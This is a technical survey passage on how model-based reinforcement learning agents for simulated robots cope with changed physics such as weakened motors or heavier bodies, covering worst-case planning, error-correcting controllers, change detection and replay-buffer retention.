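An agent trained only on the nominal robot has had no training data showing how a dead motor or a heavy torso affects its movements. Some researchers freeze such an agent and measure how well its existing networks perform on the changed robot. Others attach a small controller that learns after the change, or continue training the whole agent.

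### Planning for the worst predicted state

Herremans and colleagues take a trained MBPO agent and change only how it acts. They trained MBPO for 125,000 steps on Hopper and 15,000 on Reacher, a two-joint arm that has to touch a target, then froze every network. In the tests, they changed Hopper's torso mass and friction and Reacher's joint damping and gear ratio, one at a time and then two together.

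A standard MBPO agent acts with its policy alone. Their version also uses the world model at every step:

1. A planner, borrowed from TD-MPC2, samples action sequences around the policy's own suggestions.
2. The world model predicts the next state for each sequence.
3. The agent moves each predicted state a short distance in the direction that lowers its value the most.
4. The rollout continues from the worsened state, and the value function scores the last state.
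5. After seven rounds of sampling and scoring, the agent acts on the result and plans afresh.

The third step is a small optimisation. The agent shifts the predicted state $s'$ by $\delta$, which it updates up to three times with step size $\alpha$:

$$\delta\leftarrow\text{Proj}\left(\delta-\alpha\,\frac{\nabla V(s'+\delta)}{\lVert\nabla V(s'+\delta)\rVert}\right).$$

The projection shortens the shift $\delta$ whenever it exceeds a set radius. The method needs no information about what the tester changed, because $\delta$ can represent different changes. For example, a heavier torso and a slippery floor both leave the hopper in a slightly worse state than the model predicts.

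The planner reduced the loss of return under every perturbation, in tests with five trained agents per robot and 20 episodes each. Herremans and colleagues also ran the planner without the third step, to separate the effect of planning from that of the worsened states. This ordinary planning often brought no gain on Hopper but helped considerably on Reacher.

The method is limited by its value function, which still estimates returns for the nominal robot. This matters little if the hopper is about to fall, since a fall ends the episode whatever the torso weighs. But a heavy hopper may be unable to recover from a posture that is safe for a light one, and the old value function doesn't account for this. The agent also chooses a new shift at every predicted step, which is harsher than any fixed change of mass. Doubling the chosen radius lowered returns.

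Longer rollouts made the hopper more robust up to a point, but beyond 70 steps the accumulated prediction errors outweighed the benefit. Herremans and colleagues chose 40 steps, or 0.32 seconds of hopping, compared with the 15 steps that MBPO reaches in training. They tuned the method by hand until robustness stopped improving, which suggests that they tuned it on perturbed robots. The settings may therefore suit these perturbations better than others.

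The planner is also too slow to control Hopper in real time. On four types of graphics card, one decision with 20-step rollouts took 0.09 to 0.15 seconds. Hopper needs a new action every 0.008 seconds, so the planner was 11 to 19 times too slow. If the time grows in proportion to the rollout length, the 40-step version would be 22 to 38 times too slow. The simulator pauses while the planner computes, so the delay doesn't affect the test results, but a real hopper would fall before the second action. On Reacher, 5-step rollouts took 0.014 to 0.024 seconds, close to that robot's control interval of 0.02 seconds.

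### Plans that exploit the model's errors

The planner has one more safeguard. MBPO's world model is an ensemble of networks, and the agent ends a rollout early if any two of them disagree too much about the next state:

$$\max_{i,j}\left\lVert p_{\theta_i}(s,a)-p_{\theta_j}(s,a)\right\rVert_2>h.$$

When Herremans and colleagues removed this cutoff on Reacher, the agent did worse than the plain MBPO policy, which acts without planning. They ran this ablation only on Reacher.

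The likely cause is that a search over many action sequences tends to find ones the model overrates. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example*, measured this on published world models that plan from camera images. Their main planner samples 300 action sequences, refits its distribution to the best 30, and repeats this for 30 rounds. They executed its current plan in the simulator after every round. In a task where an agent has to get through a door in a wall, the plan's success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the model's predicted cost kept falling.

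The tests covered thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. Keeping the actions within the range of the training data prevented only some of these failures. The predicted cost separated failing plans from working ones barely better than chance, so it was not a useful warning.

These tests never changed the physics, and on the wall task the plans exploited wrong position labels in the training data. The success rates also come from executing a whole plan without replanning, whereas an agent that replans after every action, as TD-MPC2 does, has more chances to recover.

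*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) gives a similar explanation for planners that adjust actions by following the model's gradients. Nothing keeps the actions close to the training data, so the search drives the model into states that were rare in training, where its errors are large. To correct this, the paper adds the planner's own trajectories to the training data. Tian and colleagues instead keep the world model unchanged and train a small second network to infer the actions from consecutive predicted states. The planner then penalises plans whose actions don't match the inferred ones. This raised success on the wall task from 39% to 76% and added at most 3.1% to the planning time.

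Neither of these checks would reveal a dead motor. If every network in the ensemble trained on a healthy robot, they all predict the same push from the dead motor, and their disagreement stays low. A network that infers actions from predicted states would recover the planned command to the dead motor, so there would be no mismatch. The checks keep the planner away from states that the model never learned, but changed physics makes the model wrong about states it learned well. In Herremans and colleagues' method, only the worsened states account for changed physics.

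### A frozen agent with a memory

MBPO has no memory, so it can't detect that the hopper keeps landing harder than predicted. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) tests a frozen agent with a memory, QWM, which is a version of DreamerV3 for four-legged robots. Its encoder and memory also receive ten numbers computed from the robot's technical description, such as leg lengths, total mass and motor strength relative to weight. The agent trained on seven robots at once and was then tested on an eighth it had never controlled. Three different robots served in turn as the eighth.

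The tests weakened all 12 motors or added mass to the trunk, while the ten numbers still described the unchanged robot. The table gives the average episode length, out of a maximum of 1,000 steps. The other agent is a model-free policy that received the same ten numbers.

| Robot | Agent | Unperturbed | 20% less torque | 20% extra mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal-D | QWM | 949 | 743 | 798 |
| | Model-free | 530 | 244 | 309 |
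| Unitree Go1 | QWM | 974 | 782 | 769 |
| | Model-free | 602 | 281 | 298 |
| Unitree B2 | QWM | 925 | 695 | 779 |
| | Model-free | 337 | 148 | 181 |

Under perturbation, QWM kept 75% to 84% of its episode length, and the model-free policy kept 44% to 58%. But the model-free policy was already performing poorly on the unfamiliar robot before the perturbation. A policy trained on each robot alone would have been a stronger baseline, since it lasted 961 to 996 steps without perturbation, but the perturbation tests don't include it.

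The paper also compares QWM with a physics engine set to the robot's exact nominal parameters. Both predicted 45 steps of the robot's motion from the recorded actions. On the unperturbed robot, the engine's error was 0.03 and QWM's was 0.11, on a scale where 1 is the natural variance of the motion. The engine's error rose to 0.34 with 10% less torque and 0.72 with 20% less. QWM's error stayed much lower under torque loss, and under the extra mass it reached only 0.15 and then 0.21.

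A likely reason is that QWM's memory processes five real observations before the prediction starts, so it can detect that the robot is moving differently. The engine cannot use those observations. An engine that re-estimated mass or torque from recent motion could correct itself, as the paper acknowledges, so the result is evidence against fixed parameters, not against physics engines in general.

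The test is also milder than perturbing an agent trained on only one robot. QWM's training randomised each robot's mass and centre of mass and included random pushes, so only the torque loss was new. Even then, training had included similar variation, because the seven robots differ in strength relative to weight. The motors are position servos, which at 80% strength still pull each joint towards the right target, though the joint sags about 25% further under the same load. Episode length measures whether the robot stayed up, but not how well it followed its speed commands. The tests ran in the simulator Isaac Lab, not in MuJoCo.

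The reverse test gives QWM a wrong description of an undamaged robot. With errors of up to 20% in nine of the description's ten numbers (the tenth only records which way the knees bend), QWM's episodes on the Go1 shortened from 974 to 802 steps, and the model-free policy's shortened from 602 to 208. An agent that can check its description against what it observes apparently depends less on the description being accurate.

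### Old predictions as targets

When a robot no longer moves as its world model predicts, an agent can correct the model, or it can change its actions until the old predictions come true. Brito and McNamee take the second route with a method called Reflexive World Models. They train TD-MPC2 on the nominal robot for a million steps and freeze its encoder, its policy $\pi_0$ and its dynamics network $F$. A new network $\pi_c$ then adds a correction to each action:

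$$a_t=\pi_0(z_t)+\pi_c(z_t),\qquad \hat z_{t+1}=F\big(z_t,\pi_0(z_t)\big).$$

The prediction $\hat z_{t+1}$ is the state that the policy's own action would have produced on the nominal robot. After each step the controller measures how far the real state $z_{t+1}$ is from it and updates its weights $\theta_c$:

$$\theta_c\leftarrow\theta_c+\eta\,\frac{\partial\lVert\hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\rVert^2}{\partial a_0}\,\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial\theta_c},$$

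where $a_0$ and $a_c$ are the outputs of the two networks and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Training the model would lower the same error by moving the prediction towards the observation. The reversed sign moves the action instead.

Suppose a command of 1 should move a joint by 1 unit, but the motor has lost half its strength, so the joint moves by 0.5. The error's gradient with respect to $a_0$ is positive, so the correction grows until the total command is 2 and the joint again moves by 1. If the motor then recovers, the joint moves by 2 until the controller unlearns the correction.

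The method uses the outdated world model as a description of how the robot should move, so it depends on the robot still being able to move that way. It suits motors that have become weaker or stronger, which is the perturbation Brito and McNamee applied to their walking robots, but it would fail if a motor stopped working.

On Walker, with motor strengths that drifted continuously, their agent's average return was 360.56, compared with 311.67 for TD-MPC2 and 233.42 for the frozen policy without correction. For a humanoid with 17 motors, they report that movement patterns stayed coordinated, but they give no returns.

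The comparison with TD-MPC2 depends on what that agent could learn during the test. Brito and McNamee call this baseline "Full Training" and report that a million steps took 16.5 hours, compared with 1.8 hours for their method and 1.4 for the frozen policy. They describe a full run as including planning and updates to the model, policy and value function, so the baseline apparently kept training all its networks. They don't describe its replay buffer. If the buffer still held the million steps from the unchanged robot, most of each training batch would have come from before the perturbation, and the baseline's slow recovery would have little to do with its use of a world model.

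In a further comparison, the two baselines trained beforehand on randomly weakened and strengthened motors, while the paper's own agent trained only on the unchanged robot. The scores are medians over the perturbed periods, rescaled within each on-off cycle.

| Agent | Return (rescaled) | Control error (rescaled) |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexive World Models | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| TD-MPC2, trained on the perturbations | 0.36 | 1.42 |
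| Frozen policy, trained on the perturbations | 0.12 | 0.97 |

When the perturbation was off, TD-MPC2 earned more than the corrected agent. Averaging over the whole run would therefore give the corrected agent a smaller advantage than the table shows.

TD-MPC2 had the largest control error of the three but achieved three times the return of the frozen policy, probably because a gait that suits the changed robot better differs from the old one.

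The confidence intervals in these tests cover variation between perturbation cycles, so they don't measure how much the result depends on the one trained agent. The correction adds about 1.4 milliseconds per step to the frozen policy, while TD-MPC2's full training adds more than 50 milliseconds.

### Detecting the change

An agent that keeps training can respond more sharply if it detects when the physics changed. The usual tool is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954 for industrial inspection. It adds up small pieces of evidence until the total passes a threshold.

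Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection*, built their agent MBCD around it. Suppose that the agent has one model of the old physics, $p_0$, and one of the new, $p_1$. After every transition it updates a running score:

$$W_t=\max\left(0,\;W_{t-1}+\log\frac{p_1(s_{t+1},r_t\mid s_t,a_t)}{p_0(s_{t+1},r_t\mid s_t,a_t)}\right).$$

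While the old physics holds, the logarithm is negative on average, and the maximum keeps the score near zero. After a change, the logarithm is positive on average, so the score climbs. The agent declares a change when the score passes a threshold $h$.

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and slower detection. With $h=\lvert\log\alpha\rvert$, false alarms come on average no more often than once in $1/\alpha$ steps. The worst expected delay is roughly

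$$\frac{h}{D_{\text{KL}}(p_1\,\|\,p_0)}$$

steps, where the denominator is the average evidence per transition. Alegre and colleagues use $h=100$, which makes false alarms practically impossible. If a dead motor contributes 5 units of evidence per step, the alarm comes after about 20 steps, or one second on HalfCheetah. If a light wind contributes 0.1, the alarm takes 1,000 steps. A perturbation that barely affects the dynamics is slow to detect, but it also does little harm in the meantime.

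An agent has no model of a fault it has never encountered. To detect such a fault, MBCD compares the current model with a hypothetical one whose prediction is a fixed number of standard deviations from the observed outcome. Evidence of new dynamics accumulates whenever the current model's error exceeds that amount. When MBCD detects a change, the agent either returns to a stored model and policy or starts new ones.

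Alegre and colleagues tested MBCD on a HalfCheetah that faced wind, joint faults and changed target speeds in turn, without prior training on them. When a familiar condition returned, MBCD detected it within a few steps and used the stored policy. MBPO, which used one model and one policy for all conditions, lost performance at each change. MBCD did not create a separate model for wind, because wind changed the dynamics too little, and its ordinary policy worked in the wind without a significant loss of performance.

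Yang puts a CUSUM test inside a single DreamerV3 agent. It needs no second model because it monitors a number that DreamerV3 computes anyway, the gap between the code that the model predicts from memory and the code computed from the sensors. This loss also shifts slowly while the agent is still learning, so a fixed threshold would raise false alarms. Yang therefore measures each new value in standard deviations from the average of the last 100 values, and calls the result $z_t$. The test is then

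$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+z_t-0.5),\qquad\text{alarm if } S_t>8.$$

The detector takes one reading every 100 frames. If the loss jumps to 4.5 standard deviations above its usual level, the score rises by 4 each time and the alarm goes off at the third reading, after about 300 frames. A jump of 1.3 standard deviations takes 11 readings. This fits the delays of 200 to 1,000 frames under doubled gravity. In that test, the detector raised no false alarm before the change.

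The moving average that suppresses false alarms also keeps the test from detecting slow wear. If a motor weakens a little every day, the average rises with the loss and $z_t$ stays small. The test could therefore miss Brito and McNamee's drifting motor strengths.

### Discarding the old data

A detector is useful only if the agent can respond well to the alarm. When DreamerV3 continues training after a change, its replay buffer is full of transitions from the old robot. In Yang's experiment, the buffer held about 150,000 old transitions and the agent trained for 90,000 more frames, so more than 60% of the data was still outdated at the end. As a result, the world model kept learning the old robot's dynamics, and the policy kept training on them.

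Yang caps the buffer at its newest 10,000 transitions and keeps all the networks. Yang reasons that changed physics alters how states follow one another but not how sensor readings map to states, so most of what the network has learned is still useful. One comparison agent keeps the data and resets the dynamics part of the world model to random weights, a simplified version of MBCD's response. The other continues training. The table gives the average return on the Walker task of the DeepMind Control Suite. In these runs, all three agents responded at the known moment of the change.

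| Perturbation | Frames after the change | Continue training | Reset the dynamics | Discard old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half motor strength | first 30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| | next 60,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |
| Double gravity | first 30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| | next 60,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |

The agent that continued training didn't improve over the later 60,000 frames. Resetting the dynamics network eventually worked, but performance collapsed a second time while the new network learned from scratch. Discarding the data avoided most of this second collapse.

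When the detector triggered the discarding under doubled gravity, the later return was 203 higher than with continued training. Discarding at the known change time gave the same margin. Yang didn't use the detector to trigger discarding for the weakened motors.

The best agent recovered only about half of the roughly 900 reward that the Walker earned before the change. Yang trained no agent on the weakened robot from the start, so it is unclear whether the weakened robot could still earn the rest. All the results come from one task and three runs that continue from the same saved agent.

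Discarding data can also hurt performance. At 1.5 times normal gravity, the agent that continued training recovered to about 900, while the agent that discarded its data levelled off at about 716. The old experience was slightly wrong but still useful, and 10,000 transitions were too few to replace it.

### When old data is worth keeping

To find where the balance tips, Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran more conditions with five seeds each. They also start from a simple calculation. Suppose that an agent estimates one physical quantity, such as a motor's strength, from $N$ noisy measurements, a share $\rho$ of which predate a change of size $M$. Using only the newest $w$ measurements, with an outdated share $\rho_w$, changes the squared error. The gain from this restriction is

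$$(\rho^2-\rho_w^2)M^2-\sigma^2\left(\frac1w-\frac1N\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise in one measurement. The first term is the bias that the old data would have caused, and the second is the extra noise from using less data. Discarding therefore pays only if the change is large enough.

The formula correctly predicts a tipping point, but puts it far too low for a neural network. With 100,000 measurements, 90% of them outdated, and a window holding the newest 10,000, it predicts that discarding the older data helps for any change larger than about 1% of $\sigma$. In the Walker experiments, discarding lowered return by 154 points when the motors lost 40% of their strength and raised it by 68 when they lost half. The formula would put the tipping point in that range only if the noise in a single measurement were more than 40 times the motor's nominal strength. Old data is evidently more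 useful to a world model than extra measurements of one number, probably because it covers movements that a small recent sample leaves out.

The table shows DreamerV3's average returns on Walker after the change, with standard errors. In the recurring condition, the motors switch between full and half strength every 20,000 frames. The last column gives results for a buffer designed to keep a varied sample of past experience, modelled on the earlier method WMAR.

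| Change | Full buffer | Newest 10,000 transitions | Varied sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half motor strength, permanent | 177 ± 21 | 323 ± 30 | 387 ± 27 |
| One dead motor, permanent | 232 ± 40 | 404 ± 34 | 418 ± 28 |
| Half motor strength, recurring | 481 ± 17 | 290 ± 19 | 484 ± 24 |
| None | 936 ± 3 | 735 ± 27 | 816 ± 22 |

When changes recur, the agent soon needs the data it discarded. The varied sample roughly matched or beat the better of the other two buffers under every change, but it lost 120 points when nothing changed. A uniform random sample of 10,000 transitions did worse than the full buffer, so the recent window helped because its data was recent, not because it held fewer transitions.

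The gain from forgetting also depends on when the agent forgets. The recent window in the table started 40,000 frames before the change. In separate runs at half motor strength, clearing the buffer once, at the moment of the change, scored 425, compared with 288 for the permanent recent window and 220 for the full buffer. These runs started from independently trained agents, and the window's advantage over the full buffer was 68 points instead of 146. This is some evidence that results from a single saved agent, like those in Yang's paper, could change considerably with a different starting agent.

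Yang and colleagues found the same pattern on the cheetah, where the recent window raised the score by 184 points after a motor died and lowered it by 126 when a change kept recurring. TD-MPC2 still earned about 800 with its full buffer after a motor died, against 232 for DreamerV3, so forgetting had little room to help and added only 8 ± 15 points. When the changes recurred, forgetting lowered its score by 123 points. The gap between the two agents suggests that stale data harms some designs much more than others. These scores are averages over 90,000 frames of further training, so they don't show how either agent performed in the first seconds after the fault.

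These results are also relevant to Brito and McNamee's baseline. In their on-off tests, the robot returned to its unperturbed state after every perturbed stretch. If their TD-MPC2 kept its full buffer, that was probably the better choice for such a schedule, and a smaller buffer would not have fixed its poor performance.

A robot outside a simulator has no label that marks which of its data is outdated. Yang and colleagues therefore estimate how strongly each joint responds to commands. For one joint in one episode, their estimate is essentially

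$$K=\frac{\sum_t a_t\,\Delta v_t}{\sum_t a_t^2},$$

where $a_t$ is the command at step $t$ and $\Delta v_t$ is the change in the joint's velocity that follows it. If a motor loses half its strength, this number should fall by roughly half, although contacts and changes of gait also affect it. An algorithm then looks for jumps in the series and recommends discarding old data only if the change is large and the outdated data is reliably older than the rest. It chose the better buffer in 19 of 24 recorded histories, working from the complete recording each time and not live.

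In five of these runs, the motors permanently lost half their strength. The algorithm located the change one episode after it happened in all five, but recommended the right buffer in only three. In the other two, it misjudged how much of the older data was out of date, and in one of them it also underestimated the size of the change.
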